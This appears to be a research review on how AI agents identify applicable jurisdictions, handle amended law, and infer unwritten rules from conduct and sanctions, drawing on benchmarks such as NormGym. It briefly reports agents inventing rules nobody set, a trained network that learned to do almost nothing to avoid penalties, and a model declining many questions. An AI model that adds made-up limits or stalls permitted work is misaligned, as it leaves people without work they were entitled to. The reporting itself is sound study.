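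With no added instruction, the American models assumed US rules in 29% of their English answers and Chinese rules in 43% of their Chinese answers. Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When told to give a single answer, all seven models together assumed US rules in 74.5% of their English answers and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their Chinese answers. Most of the remaining Chinese answers still named no country.

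The language of the prompt affected which country's rules the models assumed more than the developer's country did. When instructed to give a single answer, the Chinese models assumed US rules in 81% of their English answers, and the American models did so in 70%. All seven models shifted in the same direction between languages under every condition.

This is good evidence that switching between the two versions of a prompt changes the country a model assumes. It doesn't show that language alone is the cause, because the versions differed in other ways. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and at least one uses a term from mainland administrative law. Some English prompts use American spelling, as in "labor unions". A human reader might also take these as clues. Wang and Suresh add that providers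 may insert hidden instructions, and that their design cannot separate the influence of training data from that of human feedback. Prompts in traditional characters or British spelling would help separate language from these other clues.

The audit also gives no error rate, because no real users asked the questions. Most people who ask about taxes in simplified Chinese probably live in mainland China, so guessing that location may often be right. The guess is wrong for someone like a Chinese student in Germany, who may not notice that the answer is about the wrong country. Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location or state which country an answer covers.

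Even when a question names the country, a model may still mix up the rules of different places. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with cases that have different outcomes in China, California and Germany. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. The contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China and on a legal representative's consent in Germany, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it. When a question named one legal system, the four leading proprietary models chose the right conclusion 98% to 100% of the time. When they had to match all three systems to conclusions from a shared list, Claude Opus 4.8 got the whole set right in 87% of cases, GPT-5.6 in 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 41%.

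The lowest scores may exaggerate the legal confusion. GPT-5.6 matched each system correctly about half the time, but it got all three right more often than the 11% or so expected if those errors were independent. Its answers must therefore usually have been entirely right or entirely wrong, a pattern that trouble with the answer format could produce. Yang and colleagues had also kept only questions on which three other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed, and the successors to those models are unlikely to have lost the relevant legal knowledge. The near-perfect scores on single systems would probably be lower on unfiltered questions.

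### Proposals for determining jurisdiction

It is not obvious whose location should determine which rules apply to an AI agent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on making AI systems follow the law, lists the possibilities: the place where the system operates, or the location of its servers, developer, deployer, user or the people its actions affect. It leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide.

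The survey also suggests that a system could work out which jurisdiction's rules apply from live location data, information about the user or deployer, and any agreement that names the applicable law. It could then look up the rules in a regularly updated database for that jurisdiction. Developers could also put rules about jurisdiction into the system's standing instructions. Kolt and colleagues call for tests of whether systems identify the jurisdiction correctly.

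These locations can be subject to different laws. In the nightdress sale, the agent might use a model from California on a server in Ireland. The server's location is a poor guide to which law applies, because a cloud provider could move the work overnight without changing anything for the retailer or the parent. Using the developer's location would apply one country's law wherever people use that developer's models.

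Elsewhere in the survey, Kolt and colleagues suggest a more useful standard, that an AI system could follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing. A human clerk who sold the nightdress would have to respect the second country's safety law wherever the clerk's computer was. This standard makes the server and the developer largely irrelevant, but the agent still has all the problems a human would have. They note that the answer can depend on where third parties are and on the kind of decision involved. Location data may give the exact location of the retailer's office but not show where the child lives.

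A database of each country's law would also not be enough to determine which law governs. Linna and Linna point out that the deciding facts, such as where someone habitually resides or where damage occurred, often require judgment. Separate agents could find the court, find the law and review the result, but they would still have to interpret the facts correctly.

### Law that has changed

An agent that has identified the right country's law may still pick the wrong version of it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the stages in a law's life: enactment, publication, sometimes a waiting period, a period of validity and termination. During the waiting period, the new law is public but not yet binding. Amendments usually state only what changes, so someone has to apply them to reconstruct the full text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which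 language models produced an exactly correct text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

A model may apply an outdated rule because its training data is too old, or it may apply a new rule to events that an older one governs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests for both mistakes with 312 questions on German statutes. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without consulting an available judge. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful after an amendment that August.

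The researchers compared models working without tools, models with web search, and models given statutes from a database containing only the versions in force on the date in the question. The table gives the share of questions on which the model's legal conclusion was fully correct.

| Model and type of question | No tools | Web search | Date-filtered statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law changed after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
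| ChatGPT-5.2, older law governs | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law governs | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |

The results without tools are hard to interpret. Many questions had yes-or-no answers, which a model can get right by luck, and none of ChatGPT-5.1's answers without tools had fully correct reasoning. But the prompt may also have lowered scores, because it told models to rely on supplied texts and to decline if the information was insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions in the table's last row. The advantage of filtering by date over web search is more convincing. Web search also did worse on older events than on recent ones, perhaps because it tends to find current law.

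A date filter works only if the agent knows which date counts. A court ruling in 2023 on a guarantee given in 2016 may have to apply the law of 2016. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drew on 51,956 Chinese judgments from 2022 to 2024, after China's new Civil Code took effect in 2021. The researchers gave nine models the facts and claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied, and in which version. All nine scored above 70% when the new code governed and below 25% when an older law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from using the new code in place of the older law.

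The models made these errors on actual cases despite doing well on separate tests of the relevant knowledge. They scored 88% or higher at identifying whether a provision came from the new code or an older statute, and above 80% on the rules about which version applies. A short reminder to consider when events happened and whether the new law was retroactive raised GPT-5.4's score on the older-law cases from 24% to 42%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from under 15% to about 47%. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%. Without the reminder, a model's scores on general reasoning tests hardly predicted its success on these cases, so stronger models will not necessarily avoid the problem.

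Huang and colleagues chose equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, so these scores do not measure performance on an ordinary caseload. A purchasing agent that places orders today will mostly need current law, but it will need older law for disputes about past orders and will encounter it when reading past decisions. *NitiBench+* (2026) found that most of the Thai court decisions it examined cite law that has since changed. It also found that only nine of the 53 legal benchmarks it reviewed record which version of a statute the correct answer relies on. High scores on the others are little evidence that a model can choose between versions.

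### Finding the authority that people obey

A rule can be legally valid but have no effect because nobody enforces it. A group may also follow someone whom no document mentions. The agent then has to learn from people's behavior whom they treat as an authority.

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build an agent that could find out which rule system is in force. GPT-4 played a newcomer to an imaginary farming village and was told to "be a good citizen". In each round, one or more chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. The other villagers, who followed fixed programs, harvested fruit and criticised anyone who broke their norm.

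The researchers gave the newcomer an added component called a normative module. Before the newcomer acted, the module predicted whether the villagers would criticise each possible harvest and whether each chieftain would. A learning rule called the weighted majority algorithm then gave more weight to chieftains whose judgments matched those of the village. For example, suppose three chieftains each start with a weight of 1 and lose half their weight after every mismatch. If they have zero, three and four mismatches after four rounds, their weights are 1, 1/8 and 1/16. The first chieftain now has 84% of the total weight, and the newcomer follows that chieftain's advice.

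One experiment tested a false claim to authority. The other villagers ignored the village's only chieftain and criticised anyone who obeyed. The agent with the module still harvested the chieftain's fruit when only one other villager was present. When there were five, it almost entirely stopped, while the agent without the module went on obeying much of the time. In another experiment, several chieftains competed and all the villagers obeyed the same one. The agent with the module chose that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting. The agent without it often failed to settle on the right fruit, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

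The task was much easier than most real ones. The villagers were unanimous, and their criticism could name the authority, as in a complaint about disobeying "Chieftain Ophilia's guidance". The researchers ran each setting only three times and did not model what anyone gained or lost by complying. Learning authority from obedience alone is also risky. If every supplier in a market ignored the safety regulator, an agent that learned this way would ignore it too, although a court could still enforce the law. It is therefore better to combine evidence about conduct with a check of legal validity.

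Wynn and colleagues returned to the idea in October 2026. In their design, the newcomer submits a draft to a separate normative module, which may call on a more powerful model. The module infers the norm and edits the draft to fit it, rather than finding the authority. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that building human normative mechanisms into agents limits what researchers can discover, because language models may handle norms differently. This objection is stronger against using such agents to study how models behave than against using them as practical tools.

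In *NormGym* (2026), a test environment where agents must learn a community's norms by interacting with it, current agents learned from their own violations but not from watching others comply with or break the rules. If the same is true of learning who has authority, an agent new to a community would have to follow the wrong authority and suffer the consequences before it found the right one.

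## How unwritten rules can be inferred from conduct and sanctions

An agent can infer unwritten rules from three kinds of evidence: how other people behave, which of their acts bring sanctions, and which of its own acts bring sanctions. The first two let it learn many rules without breaking them first.

### Weighing the evidence

Suppose a retailer sends a robot to collect goods from a supplier's warehouse, where yellow paint marks off a zone on the floor. Nobody has told the robot whether it may drive through. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each observation should change its belief:

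odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the zone is forbidden ÷ probability if it is permitted)

The odds that the zone is forbidden are the probability that it is forbidden divided by the probability that it is permitted. If the robot starts with a 0.2 probability that the zone is forbidden, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

The robot now watches ten workers walk round the zone. Each would do so with probability 0.95 if crossing it were forbidden and 0.70 if it weren't, since most routes don't cross the zone. One avoidance multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70 = 1.36, which raises the belief only to 0.25. Ten multiply them by 1.36¹⁰, or about 21, which raises the odds to 5.3 and the belief to 0.84. This assumes that the workers choose their routes independently. If nine of them were simply following the first, the ten avoidances would be little more evidence than one.

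Suppose instead that the robot sees no workers, drives in, and a supervisor shouts at it. If the probability of a shout is 0.8 when the zone is forbidden and 0.02 when it is permitted, the odds that the zone is forbidden rise by a factor of 40, from 0.25 to 10, and the robot's belief rises to 0.91. One punishment provides as much evidence as about twelve avoidances. But avoidances happen all day, and the robot can observe them without risking punishment, so together they can provide as much evidence as a punishment.

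When the supervisor shouts at a worker, the robot also has to consider that the worker chose to enter the zone, which suggests that entry is permitted. The robot's own entry doesn't suggest this, because the robot went in without knowing whether it was allowed.

| Observation | Probability if forbidden | Probability if permitted | Belief, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten workers avoid the zone | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 | 0.70¹⁰ = 0.028 | 0.84 |
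| A worker enters and the supervisor shouts | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 0.63 |
| A worker enters and nobody reacts | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294 | 0.01 |
| The robot enters and the supervisor shouts | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| The robot enters and nobody reacts | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Avoidance is stronger evidence of a rule when people give something up to avoid the zone. If the zone were a short cut that 70% of workers would take if no rule forbade it, each avoidance would multiply the odds that a rule exists by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and three would raise the robot's belief in the rule to 0.89. If the zone were a puddle that 95% would avoid anyway, the robot would learn nothing about the rule from watching them.

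People also infer norms from conduct and sanctions. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, questioned 200 Americans about two scenes. In one, a diner leaves a tray on a restaurant table and an onlooker either says nothing or asks the diner to return it. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely once the diner had left the tray, and more likely again if the onlooker objected. Their judgments correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with Bayesian models that included both norms and personal desires, but at only 0.38 with a model that left out desires. The norms were familiar, so the study did not test whether people can learn an unfamiliar rule from scratch.

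### Earlier methods

Researchers in multi-agent systems, the study of groups of interacting programs, worked on inferring unwritten rules long before language models. In *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues designed an agent that could infer the norm for using a park. Agents using their group's methods looked for sanctions and learned which situations led to them.

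Inferring rules from sanctions works badly where nearly everyone complies, because there are few sanctions to see. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) therefore start from compliant conduct in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, which dates from 2013. Their program works out what someone is trying to achieve, lists the other ways of achieving it, and notes what people always avoid. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never change in London, although London has convenient connections, there may be a rule against changing there. The basic form of the method fails, however, if anyone breaks the rule.

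Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), used the odds form of Bayes' rule to combine evidence from conduct and sanctions. They tested the method on simulated agents that ignored the rules 30% of the time. After 20 observations, about 67% of the plans it chose complied with the real rules, and it found 85% of the plans that the rules allowed. The two older approaches scored 5% or less on both measures because they inferred so many rules that hardly any plan seemed permissible. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison may favor the Bayesian method because they wrote the test rules in its notation.

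Many of these programs needed a complete list of possible rules in advance. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) instead used a grammar to generate candidate rules and searched through them randomly. Programs also needed each sanction to be given as a symbol they could recognise. In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) proposed that language models could recognise sanctions, for example by noticing that someone has told the agent off.

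### Learning rules from conduct alone

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, tested how much a newcomer can learn without seeing any sanctions. Their simulated agents gather apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian") follow up to five rules. For example, the cleaner must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, and nobody may take apples from another's land.

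The newcomer considers 68 possible rules (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations), which the researchers generated by combining conditions and thresholds. Some are sensible and others are pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing north. The newcomer initially gives each rule a 5% probability and accepts it at 95%, which requires the odds to rise by a factor of 361, from 1/19 to 19.

To update a rule's probability, the newcomer assumes that the others know the rules and pursue their own rewards within them. It calculates how much each available act would be worth to the observed agent if the rule held, and assumes the agent chooses each act with probability proportional to e^(value).

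A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose an agent can either take a neighbour's apple or leave it, where the apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition is worth −1. If there is no rule, the agent leaves the apple with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. If there is a rule, taking the apple has a net value of 0, so the agent leaves it with probability 0.5. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies a newcomer's odds that the rule exists by 0.5/0.27, or about 1.86, and ten raise its belief in the rule from 5% to over 95%. Each apple taken multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.73, or about 0.68, so an occasional theft delays the newcomer's inference but doesn't make it abandon the rule.

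The newcomer then normally plans how to gather apples without breaking any prohibition it accepts. When an obligation falls due, it switches to planning how to fulfil that obligation. In the main experiment, it followed every rule whose probability was above the 95% threshold. In other experiments, agents drew a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, followed it for 10 or 15 steps, and drew again, so they sometimes tried out rules they were unsure of.

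The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error can need millions. But it assigned an average probability of only 0.4 to the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the newcomer treated these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

The newcomer also accepted many rules that nobody was following. With all five rules in force, it had found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, or roughly four real rules and nine false ones. A quarter of the way through, 47% of its accepted rules had been real, so further observation added false rules as well as true ones. Some of the false rules were near-duplicates, such as the same duty with a different pollution threshold. The newcomer updated its belief in each rule separately,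 so accepting one did not make it doubt others that would explain the same behaviour. Near-duplicates may do little harm in practice, but other false rules would. For instance, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but regular cleaning had kept the river from getting that dirty.

Another experiment replaced ageing agents with "children" that didn't know the rules. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tended to die out even with lives of 600 steps, because a child had only one other agent to learn its role's duties from, and because agents that kept changing their rules often gave up on a duty halfway through. In a third experiment, three learners that started with no rules came to share some, many of them silly. A newcomer among other newcomers may therefore help create a rule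 that it believes already existed.

### What silly rules reveal about enforcement

An agent that knows a group's rules still needs to know whether the group enforces them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of silly rules, everyone knows the rules from the start but is unsure how many members punish violations.

Each group has 100 members, who meet in random pairs. In each pair, one member is the potential victim of an outsider and the other is a bystander. The outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the victim gains or loses nothing, but still sees whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount by signaling that they are willing to punish. Anyone can leave for good and receive 0 from then on, so, ignoring the loss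 from signaling, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

A member estimates the share of punishers by counting. The estimate is α/(α + β), where α is a starting value plus the number of punishers seen, and β is a starting value plus the number of non-punishers seen. A confident member who starts with α = 30 and β = 20 has an estimate of 0.60, and meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 0.59. A member who starts with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8 also starts at 0.60, but meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 0.40, and leaving begins to look sensible.

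Silly rules give the uncertain member more to count. They add encounters to the important ones without replacing any, so if 90% of encounters involve silly rules, a member has about ten encounters for every important one. It can find out whether people punish before it has much to lose. The researchers simulated 1,000 groups under each of three conditions:

- When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was confident of it, silly rules brought only costs. With a signalling cost of 0.02, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed. Ten signals cost a punisher up to 0.2, while the single important encounter among them was worth only 0.1 on average, because a member is the victim half the time.
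- When 60% were still punishers but a shock had left members unsure, cheap silly rules helped. About 75% of groups in which 90% of encounters involved silly rules were still going after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.
- When members were unsure and the true share of punishers had fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. Since membership now did more harm than good, leaving quickly was the better outcome.

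A newcomer can use the same reasoning only if the same people enforce both silly and important rules. The model assumes this by having each member punish either every violation or none. Real groups may be strict about clothes and lax about fraud, so a newcomer should check, where it can, whether the people who enforce the silly rules also enforce the important ones.

### Habits that look like rules

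Watching what people do cannot distinguish a rule from a habit if both lead to the same conduct. Suppose the warehouse robot assigns a 20% chance to a rule, a 10% chance to workers avoiding the yellow zone out of habit, perhaps because the floor there used to be slippery, and 70% to neither. Workers with the habit avoid the zone as reliably as workers under a rule. After ten avoidances, the robot's belief in a rule is 0.60, compared with 0.84 when it did not consider habit, and further avoidances can never raise it above two-thirds. To tell the two apart, the robot needs to see what happens when someone enters the zone.

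Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a real example from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making and repairing arrows. They keep the arrows warm in smoke and, with one exception, never use brightly coloured feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned arrow-making by keeping only the useful steps would drop much of this practice. But the Awá mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and their mockery is better evidence of a rule than the effort everyone else puts in. The man also keeps apart from the village, though, and people may be reacting to that.

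Young children often copy pointless actions, which psychologists call over-imitation, because they think the actions are norms. But according to research cited by Wynn and colleagues, children copy less when copying has a downside. This is sensible when it is unclear whether a habit is a rule, though current language models are much less selective about when they copy.

A rule may also apply to some people and not others. If only staff may cross the yellow zone, a robot that sees a staff member cross freely could wrongly conclude that it may cross too. Some rules in *NormGym* reserve doors or seats for agents with a particular shirt colour.

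### Silent, late and unfair sanctions

A lack of punishment is good evidence only if people would have noticed the act. Cranefield and colleagues separate the chance that someone notices a violation, the chance that they then react, and the chance that people punish an act for reasons unconnected with any norm. If those are 90%, 88% and 2%, a forbidden entry brings a reaction with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.88, which is about 0.8, the figure in the warehouse example. An entry that brings no reaction then lowers the robot's belief that entry is forbidden from 0.2 to 0.05. If people notice only one entry in ten, it lowers that belief only to 0.19.

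People can also sanction a breach by not replying. Suppose manufacturers would ignore 95% of strangers' enquiries that name no responsible manager if they had a rule requiring one, and 60% if they had no such rule. Each unanswered enquiry of this kind then multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 1.6. A purchasing agent that starts with a probability of 0.2 would need eight in a row to become 90% sure, when one sentence of complaint might have been enough.

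Delay makes it harder to tell which act caused the sanction. Cranefield and colleagues assume that a sanction immediately follows a violation, and *NormGym* immediately marks the offender with a red cross. If an agent changed five things in a month and its orders then fell, any of the five could be the cause. By reversing two or three changes at a time, it could find a single cause in at most three rounds, but if each round takes a month, the customers may have gone elsewhere by then.

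Finally, a punishment may reveal more about the punisher than about the rule. In online experiments, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, found that people who see the same punishment can draw opposite conclusions about what is wrong and about whether the authority is legitimate. Their model explains this as a rational result of different starting beliefs. If the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the supervisor would shout at any robot in a permitted area, a shout raises its belief that the area is off limits only from 20% to 33%.

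### Rules that nobody else has occasion to break

Some rules cannot be inferred from conduct because nobody wants to do what they forbid. This matters especially for AI agents, which can do things that people can't. For example, no human buyer sends a thousand enquiries in a night, so an agent observing human buyers will not see anyone refrain from doing so or be punished for it, and cannot learn from them whether manufacturers would object.

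An agent unsure whether an act is allowed could try it and see how others react, or it could ask. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell note that norms can differ from observed behaviour but still be reflected in members' beliefs, so asking may reveal a rule that observation would miss. If the members have never faced the case themselves, their answers are only predictions.

### Rules that change

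Bayes' rule in its simplest form assumes that the unwritten rule never changes. After a hundred avoidances, the warehouse robot would put the odds that the rule exists at trillions to one. That is far too confident, because the supplier might have dropped the rule last week. If the robot assumes a 5% chance each month that the rule has lapsed, then after a month away it can be at most 95% confident that the rule still holds, and a few unpunished entries will lead it to conclude that the rule has lapsed.

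*NormGym* keeps its rules fixed while the newcomer learns, so it does not test whether an agent can track changing norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods that adjust gradually to shifting norms without restarting learning. The difficulty is choosing how quickly to discount old evidence. An agent that does so quickly will keep up with changes in a dress code, but it may also forget a duty that arises once a year.

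Conduct can also lag behind a change in the rules. When a legislature makes seat belts compulsory, the rule changes on a particular date, but drivers take longer to change their habits. An agent that learned only by watching drivers would keep inferring the old rule for some time, so it also needs to look for announcements.

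## Tests of language-model agents on unwritten rules

Language-model agents can infer some unwritten rules from conduct and sanctions, but much less reliably than they follow rules they have been told. They also often pick up habits that no rule requires. The main evidence comes from two studies from autumn 2026, both co-authored by Gillian Hadfield. In *NormGym*, an agent enters a simulated café as a newcomer, and anyone there who breaks a hidden rule gets a visible mark. In the study by Wynn and colleagues, the agent joins a debate whose members stop answering if it breaks a hidden rule. Both studies use silly rules so that a model cannot simply recall the right answer from its training data.

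### A café with a hidden rule

The newcomer in *NormGym* moves around a grid one square at a time, among five to nine other agents. Its errand has two parts, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door. The newcomer earns 10 points for each part and loses 20 for each violation of the hidden rule, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole errand. The environment doesn't block violations, but a red cross immediately appears on the offender for one step.

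The researchers wrote 50 rules in four families:

- Access rules (12) limit where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- Procedure rules (11) govern how or when an agent may act, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination rules (16) fix the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to zigzag or bend to the left.
- Allocation rules (11) share out places. In one, agents in orange shirts must leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right.

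The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it sees a picture of the room and a list of everyone's positions, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess at the rule and its confidence in that guess. One of the other agents ignores the rule, so the newcomer can observe violations.

The researchers then freeze the newcomer's last guess and run six tests for each rule, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a library. They arrange each test so the shortest route breaks the rule, which prevents the newcomer from complying by accident. To succeed, the newcomer must finish both parts of the errand without a violation. The table shows the success rates in the café.

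| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the rule | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

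Models failed mostly because they did not work out the rule. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule cut its failure rate from 56% to about 9%, which suggests that roughly five-sixths of its failures came from not inferring it. The errands themselves were easy for the best model, Opus 5, which completed 95.7% of their parts. When it had to apply what it had learned in unfamiliar places, it succeeded in 51.3% of tests, almost as often as in the café.

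Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes entirely from the queue rules. On the other 34 rules, Opus 5 succeeded in 50% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 55%, so the overall ranking depends on how many queue rules the researchers included.

The 88% human figure counts only the best result on each rule. Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, so about four people tried each rule. If every attempt either fully succeeded or fully failed, with the same chance of success each time, an average success rate of 41% would produce a best-of-four figure of 88%. The researchers collected these results to check that people could solve the tasks, and the results do not show that people usually outperform Opus 5.

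Four smaller open-weight models succeeded in at most 3.3% of the café tests. This is weak evidence of how well they infer rules, because none completed half of the errand parts in the café.

The researchers also trained simpler neural networks by trial and error, one for each rule, for a million steps each. One type completed every errand in the café when violations and collisions carried no penalty. With penalties, it learned to avoid them by doing very little. It completed only 10.7% of the errand parts, and in about a fifth of the tests it only waited.

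### What changes a model's belief

To see how the newcomers learned, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each guess for accuracy from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these ratings and disagreed with 14%. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all. The models kept breaking the rules for the remaining 150 steps, so they still had evidence to learn from.

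A model's guess improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents broke this imagined rule in 173 moves and never received a red cross for it. The model dropped the guess only when it received a penalty itself.

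This is a serious error on the Bayesian account of learning from conduct. A red cross marks every real violation in the café, so a single unmarked move was enough to refute the belief. Even if the model overlooked half of all crosses at random, ten unmarked moves should have cut the odds of the belief by a factor of about a thousand. The human participants, by contrast, mostly said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

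The models may rely more on their own violations than on other agents' partly because of how the evidence was presented. A newcomer receives written notice when it incurs a penalty, and its memory keeps up to five of its older penalties as well as the last ten steps. Other agents' penalties appear in the prompts only as crosses in the picture. The paper's main text describes the written information as covering everyone's sanctions, but the printed prompts include no written record of other agents' penalties. If the printed prompts are complete, a model that reads text better than pictures would learn more from its own violations for that reason alone.

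Timing may also exaggerate the difference. The newcomer tends to break a rule when its guess is wrong, which is when it has the most to correct, but other agents break rules even after the newcomer has guessed correctly. A perfect learner would therefore show some of this difference too.

The final guesses also contained many rules that didn't exist. The researchers split each guess into separate rules and found that 43% of those stated by Opus 5 were unsupported additions. Another 29% repeated the instructions, such as the one to avoid collisions. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. The share of correct rules is low partly because each café has only one hidden rule and Opus 5 often listed four or more. Extra rules also do little harm if they forbid only things the agent didn't need to do, which may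 be why Opus 5 still achieved the best score. They would do more harm on an errand that required some of the forbidden actions.

Sanctions don't always make models more cooperative. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes experiments in which agents contribute to a public good and can pay to punish one another. This option raises contributions in human groups. The agents did punish one another, but the option lowered contributions in four of the nine models for which the researchers could make the comparison. An agent may therefore notice a sanction and still draw the wrong conclusion about how to act.

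### Training a model to infer rules

*NormGym* also tests whether Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, can learn the missing ability through training. Training used 33 of the rules, with a separate run for each family, and testing used 17 others. Depending on the version of the training, the model practised picking the hidden rule from a list, choosing a permitted move, judging whether another agent's move broke the rule, or a mixture of the last two.

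| Exercise | Score on the exercise before and after training | Success in the café with new rules |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0% |
| Pick the rule from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge another agent's move | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0% |
| Choose moves and judge them | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model clearly learned the exercises, including on rules it had not practised. But little of this carried over to the café, where it had to collect evidence, form a guess and act on it. The version trained only to judge others reached about 80% accuracy but never completed an errand without a violation. It was no better than the untrained model at the errands themselves, so its skill at judging had little chance to affect the results.

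Even the best result, 13.7%, is modest. It represents seven successes in 51 tests, with three café tests for each of 17 new rules, while 3.9% represents two. The researchers used one random seed, so another run could change the order of the exercises. After training, the model's guesses still barely changed when it saw other agents break the rule.

This experiment shows that a high score on a norm-judging exercise is poor evidence that an agent can pick up a new rule while working. Training a stronger model might still work, because the model tested here had only four billion parameters and completed less than a quarter of its errand parts before training, so it had much to learn besides norms.

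### A debate that ignores rule-breakers

Wynn and colleagues penalized rule-breaking with silence instead of a red cross. Their newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, debates difficult multiple-choice questions with two GPT-5 Nano agents that know the group's rule and follow it. In each of three rounds, the agents read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. If the newcomer's previous message broke the rule, the other two reply only "No response." Losing their reasoning lowers the newcomer's accuracy, which gives it a practical incentive to learn the rule. Over 50 questions, it mostly watches at first and gradually takes part more.

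The researchers used 48 rules about how to write a message. They adapted 38 from the kind of instruction used to test whether models follow orders, such as including a check mark, writing exactly three paragraphs or opening with "Great question!" The other ten involve invented words. One requires "drendal" instead of "and", while another requires every message to begin with "gramblix".

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the rule, even when it was a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that an agent needs a separate component for working out norms.

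Some of this failure may have a simpler explanation. The newcomer's instructions don't mention that a rule might exist, but they do require it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others are unwilling to engage. A model with those instructions could reasonably treat silence as reluctance to talk and respond with more encouragement. The baseline therefore shows that these models do not spontaneously look for a hidden rule, but it is weaker evidence that they couldn't find one if they looked.

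### Four ways to add a normative module

The researchers then gave the newcomer a normative module to edit its drafts, and compared four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to resemble transcripts of the group's earlier conversations, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two and then rewrites the draft to fit that description.
- Contrastive compares messages from the established members with newcomer messages that met with silence, and looks for the difference.
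- Theory of Mind keeps a record of its own beliefs about the rule and of what each established member seems to believe and enforce. It combines these into a new guess after each debate.

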